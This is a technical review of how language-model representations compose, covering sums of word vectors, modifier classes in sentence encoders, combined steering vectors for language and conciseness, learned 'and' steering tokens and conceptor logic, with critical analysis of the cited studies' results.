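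High similarity to a sum also follows from moderate similarity to each word. If a phrase has a cosine of 0.75 with each of its two words, and the words have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the phrase's cosine with their sum is (0.75 + 0.75) / √3 ≈ 0.87, about what the Google and Mistral models score on compounds.

Nagar and colleagues compared the sum of the word vectors with paraphrases for phrases that contain a colour. In the Google and Mistral models, "red ball" was closest to "red-colored ball", then to the sum, then to "ball is red-colored", and then to either word alone. "Ball is red-colored" may have ranked below the sum because its extra words or different grammar moved its vector.

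A stricter test would use reversed pairs, as Yu and Ettinger did. The plain sum must fail it because it is the same in either order, and the fitted weighted sum would do little better. For Google's model, the weights are 4.07 for the first word and 2.99 for the second. If the words have a cosine of 0.5, the weighted sums for "house guest" and "guest house" have a cosine of 0.98. The encoders might distinguish the two phrases well, but a high average score for addition would not show whether they do.

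To test new combinations, Nagar and colleagues created 10,000 compounds such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, the sum scored 0.862 on these and 0.854 on real ones. Their conclusion that compositionality comes from the architecture rather than the training data does not follow, because the models had learned from text how to combine familiar words. Only a comparison with untrained models could separate the two causes. The similar scores are also slightly worrying, because many real compounds have meanings that their parts do not predict, so they should fit the sum less well than invented ones.

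Human ratings give some evidence that the vectors reflect such meanings. In the three newer models, the easier people found it to predict a compound's meaning from its parts, the closer its vector tended to be to the sum. These correlations were weak (0.22–0.28), and BERT's was −0.11.

### Which modifiers sentence encoders support

An average over all phrases can hide differences between kinds of adjective. Mohr and colleagues therefore define a separate condition for each class. Let f be the encoder, m a modifier and h a noun. The encoder supports class τ to within an error of ε_τ if there is a map Φ_τ with

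‖f(m h) − Φ_τ(f(m), f(h))‖ ≤ ε_τ

for every valid phrase in the class. This is the homomorphism condition with a tolerance, and a lookup table can satisfy it in the same way. Mohr and colleagues neither restrict the map nor fit one, and they do not measure ε_τ. Their evidence comes from how well the encoder retrieves paraphrases.

They argue that similarity-based encoders suit intersective and subsective modifiers, which keep the phrase in the noun's category, and that relational, modal and privative modifiers are increasingly difficult. Their argument about privative modifiers is geometric. Suppose "toy gun" and "pistol" each have a cosine of 0.9 with "gun", which is an angle of about 26 degrees. They are then at most 52 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.62. An encoder therefore cannot place "toy gun" very close to "gun" and also far from real guns. This argument applies to a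 single overall similarity score, but a language model could also use a separate direction to distinguish real from fake.

In the retrieval test, the encoder had to find the right paraphrase for each of 4,000 phrases among 4,000 candidates. Mohr and colleagues tested an existing encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, before and after further training on 3.3 million pairs, each made up of two synonyms or a term and its definition. Some versions were also trained on hard negatives, which are wrong definitions made by rules such as inserting "not". The table gives the percentage of phrases for which the right paraphrase ranked first.

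| Modifier class | Before training | After training, with hard negatives | After training, without hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | 33.2 | 40.3 | 37.7 |
| Subsective | 22.9 | 27.9 | 27.5 |
| Relational | 35.6 | 19.4 | 27.1 |
| Modal | 19.4 | 19.6 | 18.8 |
| Privative | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| All | 23.5 | 23.4 | 24.0 |

Relational phrases score highest with the original encoder, contrary to the predicted order. After training, the order is roughly as predicted. Mohr and colleagues explain that an encoder learns from synonyms and definitions which expressions refer to the same things, but not the hidden relation in a phrase such as "electric car". They conclude that training data must match the type of composition.

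Hard negatives may have caused part of the relational loss, because the version without them lost only about half as much. But that version also averaged several layers instead of using only the last, so the averaging could explain some or all of the difference.

The low privative scores partly reflect the choice of paraphrases. For "spurious ticket", the test's correct answer was "pass lookalike", but the encoder ranked "bogus ticket" first. For "toy ticket", it selected "play ticket", which counted as wrong even though Mohr and colleagues accept it as a valid paraphrase. These errors don't show that the encoder confuses fake things with real ones. The relational errors are more informative. For "community cup", the encoder ranked "city cup" above a phrase about a container owned by local communities, which came 864th.

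Two versions of the encoder differed only in whether they were trained with hard negatives. Both put the right definition among the first ten for about 65% of terms, but hard negatives raised the AUC for telling a correct definition from one with an inserted "not" from 0.53 to 0.98. The original encoder scored 0.47, slightly below chance. The test produced wrong definitions by the same rule as the training, so the encoder may have learned to give low scores to definitions that contain "not" rather than to represent negation.

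Mohr and colleagues found that training with hard negatives lowered the average cosine between random texts from 0.126 to 0.012, while the effective number of dimensions stayed at about 247. They infer that training rearranges the existing space rather than expanding it. Combining layers gave no consistent benefit, because the last layer already contained most of the useful information before their training began.

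Relational, modal and privative modifiers remain difficult, and Mohr and colleagues know of no large training sets that label relations or mark exclusion from a category. A test in another domain, matching questions to short database labels such as "deathPlace", suggests that such data could help. General training raised the share of right answers in the top ten from 60.8% to 64.9%, while 300 steps of training on the task itself raised it to 84.5%. Some of that gain may come from learning the style of the labels.

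### A different shift for each concept

Retrieval scores do not reveal how a modifier moves a noun's vector inside a language model. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured such movements for whole contexts instead of adjectives. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others, such as one about the concept's sensory properties. The displacement of a word w is

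φ(w) = r(w in the new context) − r(w in the neutral context)

Hu and colleagues found that a context moves different words in different directions and by different amounts, whereas adding one fixed vector would move them all identically. In their detailed analysis of four models, the main direction of variation explained only 7–15% of the variance. They conclude that no single vector can describe the effect of a context.

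That percentage measures variation around the average displacement, so a constant shift with random noise could give the same result. The measured angles are more useful. The typical angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was about 38–50 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random directions, so 41–62% of a displacement's squared length lies along the shared direction. A fixed vector would therefore capture roughly half of the change and miss the part that depends on the word.

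The remaining part is partly systematic. Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones (correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and deviation). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether one model's displacements help predict another's. For example, they predicted how a word moves in Llama by averaging the Llama displacements of other words, giving more weight to words that moved similarly to it in Qwen. These predictions were better than those made with random weights, even after the researchers removed the average displacement. Similar groups of words therefore move together in different models.

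This regularity is a reason to prefer maps that depend on the noun, such as an adjective matrix or a tensor correction, over a constant shift. But the prediction method predicts a word's displacement from its displacement in another model, so it does not provide a map from the word's own vector to its displacement.

The results may not carry over directly to adjectives. The prompts differ in wording as well as meaning, so some of the shared shift may come from wording. The shift may also behave differently from one adjective to another. If the modifier classes describe what models do, displacements should be nearly the same across nouns for "red" and vary more for "skilful" or "fake".

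## Steering towards several concepts at once

A context seems to move each word's vector somewhat differently, but most steering methods add the same vector to every prompt. If one vector makes a model answer in German and another makes it answer briefly, the simplest way to get a short German answer is to add both.

### Interference between two vectors

Let u and v be steering vectors of length one, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which for such vectors equals their inner product. Adding both moves the activation along u by

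(u + v) · u = u · u + v · u = 1 + c

and along v by the same amount.

| Cosine c | Movement along each vector | Length of the sum | Scaling that restores a movement of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The extra c is the cross-talk that appeared earlier between "red" and "large". When the cosine is −0.5, the vectors partly cancel. Doubling the sum restores the intended movement but gives the edit a length of 2, and longer edits are more likely to disrupt the text. At a cosine of −1, the sum is zero, so scaling it cannot restore the movement.

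Small overlaps can add up. Adding ten unit vectors with a cosine of 0.1 between every pair moves the activation 1.9 units along each, instead of 1. A small overlap can also have a large effect when the strengths are unequal. If u has strength 1, v has strength 8 and their cosine is −0.1, the activation moves only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units along u.

The effect on the output depends on how later layers read the activation. If they respond to its inner product with u, the response grows by 1 + c. If they use a clean probe for u, which is unaffected by v, the response grows by 1 at any cosine other than 1 or −1. A high cosine therefore means that the concepts may interfere, but it doesn't measure how much.

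### Adding a language to a style

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues tested such sums on four Llama and Qwen models in September 2026. They computed each language vector by subtracting the average activation for 260 English sentences from the average for 260 sentences in the target language. The conciseness vector came from 540 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt had an instruction such as "Be concise" and the other did not. They scaled every vector to length one, so a separate strength setting determined the size of the edit.

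They first steered with one vector at a time, trying four layers and five strengths in each model. Language steering failed at the latest of the four layers at all five strengths. They used the following settings for the combined edits.

| Model | Language: layer | Language: strength | Conciseness: layer | Conciseness: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16 | 4 | 36 | 8 |
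| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 | 40 | 22 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 80 | 28 | 80 |

In every model, Kang and colleagues steer language about a fifth of the way through the layers and conciseness a little before the middle. The steering strengths are larger for the Qwen models because their activations are larger. Three of the eight strengths are the highest that Kang and colleagues tried, so the best values may be higher.

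The score for a combined edit is the harmonic mean of three measures: the share of answers in the target language, their relevance, and how much shorter they are than normal. One low value reduces a harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.54 but an average of 0.7.

By this score, adding the language and conciseness vectors generally worked less well than asking for both in the prompt. Results also varied considerably between languages, and Llama-3.1-8B did worst. Even an answer published as a success can leave out much of what was asked. Asked how vaccinations protect people and what herd immunity is, the steered model replied in faulty German that vaccines protect against infections, and that no infection means no illness and no pain, but it did not mention herd immunity.

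### Whether layers and cosines explain the results

According to Kang and colleagues, van der Weij et al. (2024) found that several steering vectors interfered destructively when summed into one edit, whereas Stolfo et al. (2025) successfully added two vectors at different layers on a small set of prompts. Kang and colleagues propose that the failures came from unsuitable layers and strengths, and that addition works if each vector is added at its own best layer.

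Kang and colleagues do not report the natural control, which would be to add both vectors at the same layer and see whether performance drops, so their explanation of the earlier failures remains a conjecture. The conciseness results also show that giving each vector its own layer is not enough to match a plain request.

The language and conciseness vectors are nearly orthogonal at most depths but have a slight positive cosine in late layers. Kang and colleagues suggest, as a second explanation, that this overlap makes the pair less reliable. This is doubtful because, under the formula for interference, a slight positive cosine means that each vector slightly reinforces the other, which should produce a small overshoot rather than a weaker effect. The overlap was larger for languages that the models split into more tokens, so it may partly reflect the length of the text.

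The measured cosines also compare vectors from the same layer, whereas the edits are added at different layers. By the time the conciseness vector is added at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, eight layers have already processed the language edit and may have changed it. Overlap in late layers could still matter if both edits eventually produce similar changes there. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering vectors for reasoning, found that adding such vectors at most layers of Llama-3.1-8B produced similar average shifts at the final layer, which is some evidence that the choice of layer is not decisive.

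Sampling error is a smaller concern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, on most datasets, about 150 examples were enough to produce a vector whose cosine with one estimated from 500 examples was above 0.95. If two estimated vectors each have a cosine of 0.95 with their true directions and their errors are independent, the cosine between them is only about 10% smaller than the cosine between the true directions.

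A high cosine does not make two goals compatible either. In early layers, Kang and colleagues found cosines of about 0.6 to 1 between the vectors for different languages, probably because they all point away from English. Adding the German and French vectors would move the activation far along both, but an answer cannot be entirely in both languages.

### Why one vector can work on some prompts only

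*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains unreliable steering differently. It defines the ideal edit for a prompt as the difference between the current activation and one that would produce a fluent answer with the desired concept. This difference is a weighted sum of many concept directions, which need not be orthogonal. A steering vector averaged over other prompts usually has one component along the ideal edit and another perpendicular to it.

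An edit's angle to the ideal edit is not enough to predict its result. Suppose the ideal edit is (1, 0). The vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) both have a cosine of 0.89 with it. But if a positive second coordinate strengthens the target concept and a negative one strengthens a competing concept, the first vector may succeed where the second fails.

Gao and colleagues prove that one can estimate the size of the perpendicular part but not whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference vector. They report that experiments on 100 concepts are consistent with this. Part of the structure would appear whatever the vectors are, because if the contributions of all concepts add up to the ideal edit, their perpendicular parts must cancel.

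They also argue that overlap is unavoidable because a space with d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Not all concepts can then be perfectly independent, but any two may still interfere very little, since even random directions are nearly orthogonal in a space that large.

### Summed vectors against a learned "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues report the most negative result for addition in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (January 2026). They trained one input vector, or steering token, for each of 15 requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Spanish, in lower case or in 10 to 50 words, so that a model given the token would respond as if it had read the instruction. They then trained a separate "and" token to go between two of these tokens, leaving the model and the other tokens unchanged.

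The table shows the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every requirement. "New" means that at least one requirement was excluded from the "and" token's training.

| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | New triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 47.1 |
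| Steering tokens joined by the learned "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| Learned "and" plus written instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 62.9 |

New pairs are harder even with written instructions, which involve no training on "and". One reason is that some requirements conflict, such as title case and German capitalization rules.

The experiment in the first row does not isolate addition as the cause of the failure. Radevski and colleagues added every vector at layer 10 and multiplied each by 3, a setting they had chosen using single requirements, but they do not report how often a single vector succeeded. If each vector met its own requirement 13% of the time, independently of the other, pairs would succeed about 1.6% of the time even without interference. The steered answers were also barely coherent, with an average quality rating of 1.1 out of 5. The edit may have been too strong, and the sum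 of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either vector alone.

The learned "and" can be tested in practice against the law that swapping the two sides makes no difference. With steering tokens side by side, reversing the order changed accuracy on pairs by 25.3 percentage points on average. Using the ordinary word "and" reduced this change to 12.9 points, and using the learned token reduced it to 5.3. A sum of vectors is the same in either order, but it had by far the worst accuracy.

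The learned token has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with its closest entries in the vocabulary, so it is not a near-copy of the English word. It also worked for three requirements after training only on pairs. But the model's layers still do the combining, so the token does not give a simple map from the representations of two requirements to the representation of both.

### From vectors to conceptors

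A steering vector keeps only the average of a set of activations, while a conceptor also records how the activations spread around the space. Jaeger developed conceptors in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) for an older type of network that processes a sequence step by step.

Let R be the average of the matrices xxᵀ over the activations x in a set of examples. The conceptor is

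C = R (R + a⁻² I)⁻¹

where a is a positive number called the aperture. This matrix is the best compromise between reproducing the examples and keeping its own entries small. In each main direction of R, it multiplies an activation's component by

weight = s / (s + a⁻²)

where s is the average squared component of the examples in that direction. With an aperture of 1, the conceptor keeps 80% of a component if s = 4 and 20% if s = 0.25. Raising the aperture to 2 increases these figures to 94% and 50%. The soft projection that Moreira and colleagues trained for sentences has the same form.

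Jaeger defined the logical operations as

NOT C = I − C

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

The last line is De Morgan's law. If a direction has a weight of 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, its weight in A AND B is

1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.5 − 1) = 1 / 2.11 ≈ 0.47

This is slightly below the smaller weight and slightly above the product, 0.45. The weight in A OR B is 0.91.

The formulas are easier to understand in terms of the data. With an aperture of 1, the weight is s/(s + 1), so s = 9 gives 0.9 and s = 1 gives 0.5. OR adds the two values of s, as if combining both sets of examples, which gives s = 10 and a weight of 10/11, or 0.91. NOT replaces s with 1/s. AND adds the reciprocals of the two values to get the reciprocal of the new s. Here that is 1/9 + 1 = 10/9, so s = 0.9 and the weight is 0.9/1.9, or 0.47.

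### Which laws of logic survive

Repeating a concept changes the result. For a direction with a weight of 0.9,

0.9 AND 0.9 = 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1) ≈ 0.82

and a third repetition lowers the weight to 0.75. The reason is that AND treats the second copy as new evidence and halves s from 9 to 4.5. Sums of word vectors make a similar mistake, although there repetition strengthens the concept instead of weakening it.

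As with Lewis's matrices, "A and not A" is not zero. Jaeger proved that double negation and De Morgan's laws hold, and that order and grouping do not matter. The distributive law fails, as does absorption, which says that "A and (A or B)" equals A. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, "A and (A or B)" gives 0.83 instead of 0.9.

If all weights are 0 or 1, AND becomes the exact projection onto the intersection of two subspaces, and repetition does no harm. The soft version is useful because exact intersections are usually empty. It only partly solves this problem, because a direction with zero weight in either conceptor also has zero weight in the conjunction. The simple formula for AND also requires inverses, which do not exist if any weight is zero. Jaeger therefore gives a longer formula that works only within the directions both conceptors use.

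### The first combined conceptors in language models

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, applied the method to GPT-J. They collected final-token activations from prompts with examples of a task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then compared steering by adding the average activation with steering by multiplying the model's activation by a conceptor.

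On single tasks, the conceptor was more accurate than the average vector. For example, it produced the right opposite 52.1% of the time, against 20.5% for the vector. On some tasks, much of the gap arose because the average includes activity common to all text. Subtracting a general mean raised the vector's accuracy on capital cities from 32.0% to 63.9%, compared with 81.6% for the conceptor.

They also tested three composite tasks, such as translating a word into French and giving its opposite. The AND of two conceptors did better than the average of the two tasks' vectors on all three, and on the translation task it also did better than a vector computed from examples of the composite task. The comparison was less favourable to addition than it could have been, because the formulas for composite tasks use averages without the mean correction.

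These tasks also involve a different kind of "and". Turning "hot" into "froid" requires applying two functions in succession, whereas "red and square" requires two properties to hold together. AND does not depend on order, which is harmless here because translating first and finding the opposite first give the same result. It could not distinguish between the two orders if they gave different results.

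### Related and unrelated pairs

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied AND and AND-NOT to broader concepts in Gemma-2-2B. They built each conceptor by pooling both sides of 100 pairs of contrasting sentences. The sentiment conceptor, for example, covers both positive and negative language, so steering with it should make an answer more emotional rather than more cheerful.

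The table shows what the operations should do in an idealised case where both conceptors have the same main directions. The weights are invented.

| Direction | Sentiment | Politics | Sentiment AND politics | Sentiment AND NOT politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly sentiment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Mainly politics | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shared | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

AND keeps only what the concepts share, so it should keep little if the overlap is small. AND-NOT keeps what belongs to the first concept alone. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured overlap by taking the ten main directions of each concept and averaging the squared cosines between the two subspaces. The overlap was about 0.19 for political leaning and sentiment, and about 0.50 for abortion and LGBTQ rights. Their appendix gives 0.28 and 0.53 for layer 15.

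The first pair, which they call nearly orthogonal, overlaps more than two random ten-dimensional subspaces in this model would (about 0.004). Part of the excess probably comes from the average activation, which is likely to be a main direction for every concept because the method does not subtract it. If the concepts shared only that one direction out of ten, their overlap would already be 0.10.

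The test used 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair of concepts. Each question had one answer involving both concepts, one involving only the first, one involving only the second, and one involving neither. The table gives the average probability of the answer that each edit should favour.

| Edit | Answer it should favour | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics AND sentiment | both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
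| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment AND NOT politics | sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights | abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that AND needs substantial overlap between the concepts, but AND raised the probability of "both" by 0.06 in the low-overlap pair and by 0.05 in the other pair. The probabilities therefore do not support the predicted difference. In the low-overlap pair, AND also raised the probability of the answer about politics alone from 0.28 to 0.31, and the model did not choose "both" more often.

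AND-NOT worked differently in the two pairs. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, it lowered the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22, as expected if it removes that concept. For sentiment and politics, the probability of the political answer hardly changed. The sentiment answer gained mainly from the neutral answer, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The ordinary sentiment conceptor had raised the sentiment answer only to 0.28, so adding NOT helped, but probably not by removing political content.

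All these effects are small, and each figure comes from the best settings for that edit. The test also doesn't compare the edits with adding or subtracting ordinary steering vectors, which would be the most relevant comparison. Adding u − v to the activation would move it by 1 − c along u and by the opposite amount along v, so this could also favour one concept over the other.

### Stability and its cost

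Steering too strongly can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a combination of settings degenerate if it makes answers more than twice as long as normal on average. By this measure, 13% of combinations were degenerate for conceptors, compared with 58% for adding a vector.

Both figures depend on which versions one compares. The 13% is for a mild edit that mixes the original activation h with the conceptor's output:

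h′ = (1 − β) h + β C h

Replacing the activation with a multiple of Ch steered more effectively but produced degenerate output in 38% of settings. The 58% figure is for adding the raw average activation, which includes activity common to all text. Subtracting the average for random sentences first reduced that figure to 30%, below the 38% for conceptor replacement. The percentages also depend on the strengths tested, which went up to 5 for the vectors but only from 0.4 to 0.8 for the mild conceptor edit.

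The mild edit is stable because it multiplies each component of the activation by a number between 1 − β and 1, so it can weaken components but never lengthen the activation. Later layers usually rescale their input, so weakening other components can make the target concept relatively stronger. But if the activation has no component in any of the concept's directions, the conceptor cannot add one.

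Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues nevertheless claim that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding a vector can, because its ten main directions contain at least 95% of the difference between positive and negative sentiment in the Gemma models. However, containing a direction does not let a conceptor push every activation along it. Since C(−h) = −Ch, a conceptor treats opposite activations symmetrically, whereas adding a "positive" vector shifts both in the same direction. In their test, a standard vector for positive sentiment beat the unsteered model on 64% of positive prompts and only 16% of negative ones, while the conceptor did so on 76% and 48%. The conceptor was better at amplifying whichever sentiment the prompt called for, which is a different task from making every answer positive.

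### What successful steering implies about the model

When adding two vectors produces a short German answer, the model's later layers can respond to both at once. This is evidence of some independence between language and length in those layers. The model may not form the same sum when a prompt asks for a short answer in German. Kang and colleagues took each vector from text that varied one attribute at a time. They do not report the fit test for this case, which would check whether their sum matches the change in activation that a combined request causes.

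Different edits can have the same effect, so a successful vector need not be the one the model uses. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this by training three steering vectors for the same purpose, each orthogonal to the others. Performance fell with each additional vector, whereas an earlier study by Jacob and Turner had found comparable performance. To the extent that several orthogonal vectors do work, the cosine between a vector for "German" and a vector for "brief" depends on which ones the researcher finds, so it is not a fixed property of the two concepts.

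Postmus and Abreu point out that a conceptor can be merged into the weight matrices that follow it, so a transformer could in principle carry out such an operation with its ordinary weights. The experiments do not show that any model has learned to do so. A failed edit also does not rule out additive structure. In the steering-token study, for example, the summed vectors may have failed because their settings were unsuitable.

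A more direct test would be to prompt the model for a short German answer and remove one component at a time. If the model uses separate components and adds them, removing the language component should give a short English answer, and removing the conciseness component should give a long German one. Restoring each component should bring back only its own effect. Even these results would establish addition only for two style instructions, which can apply to almost any answer, and not for phrases that attach different properties to different objects.
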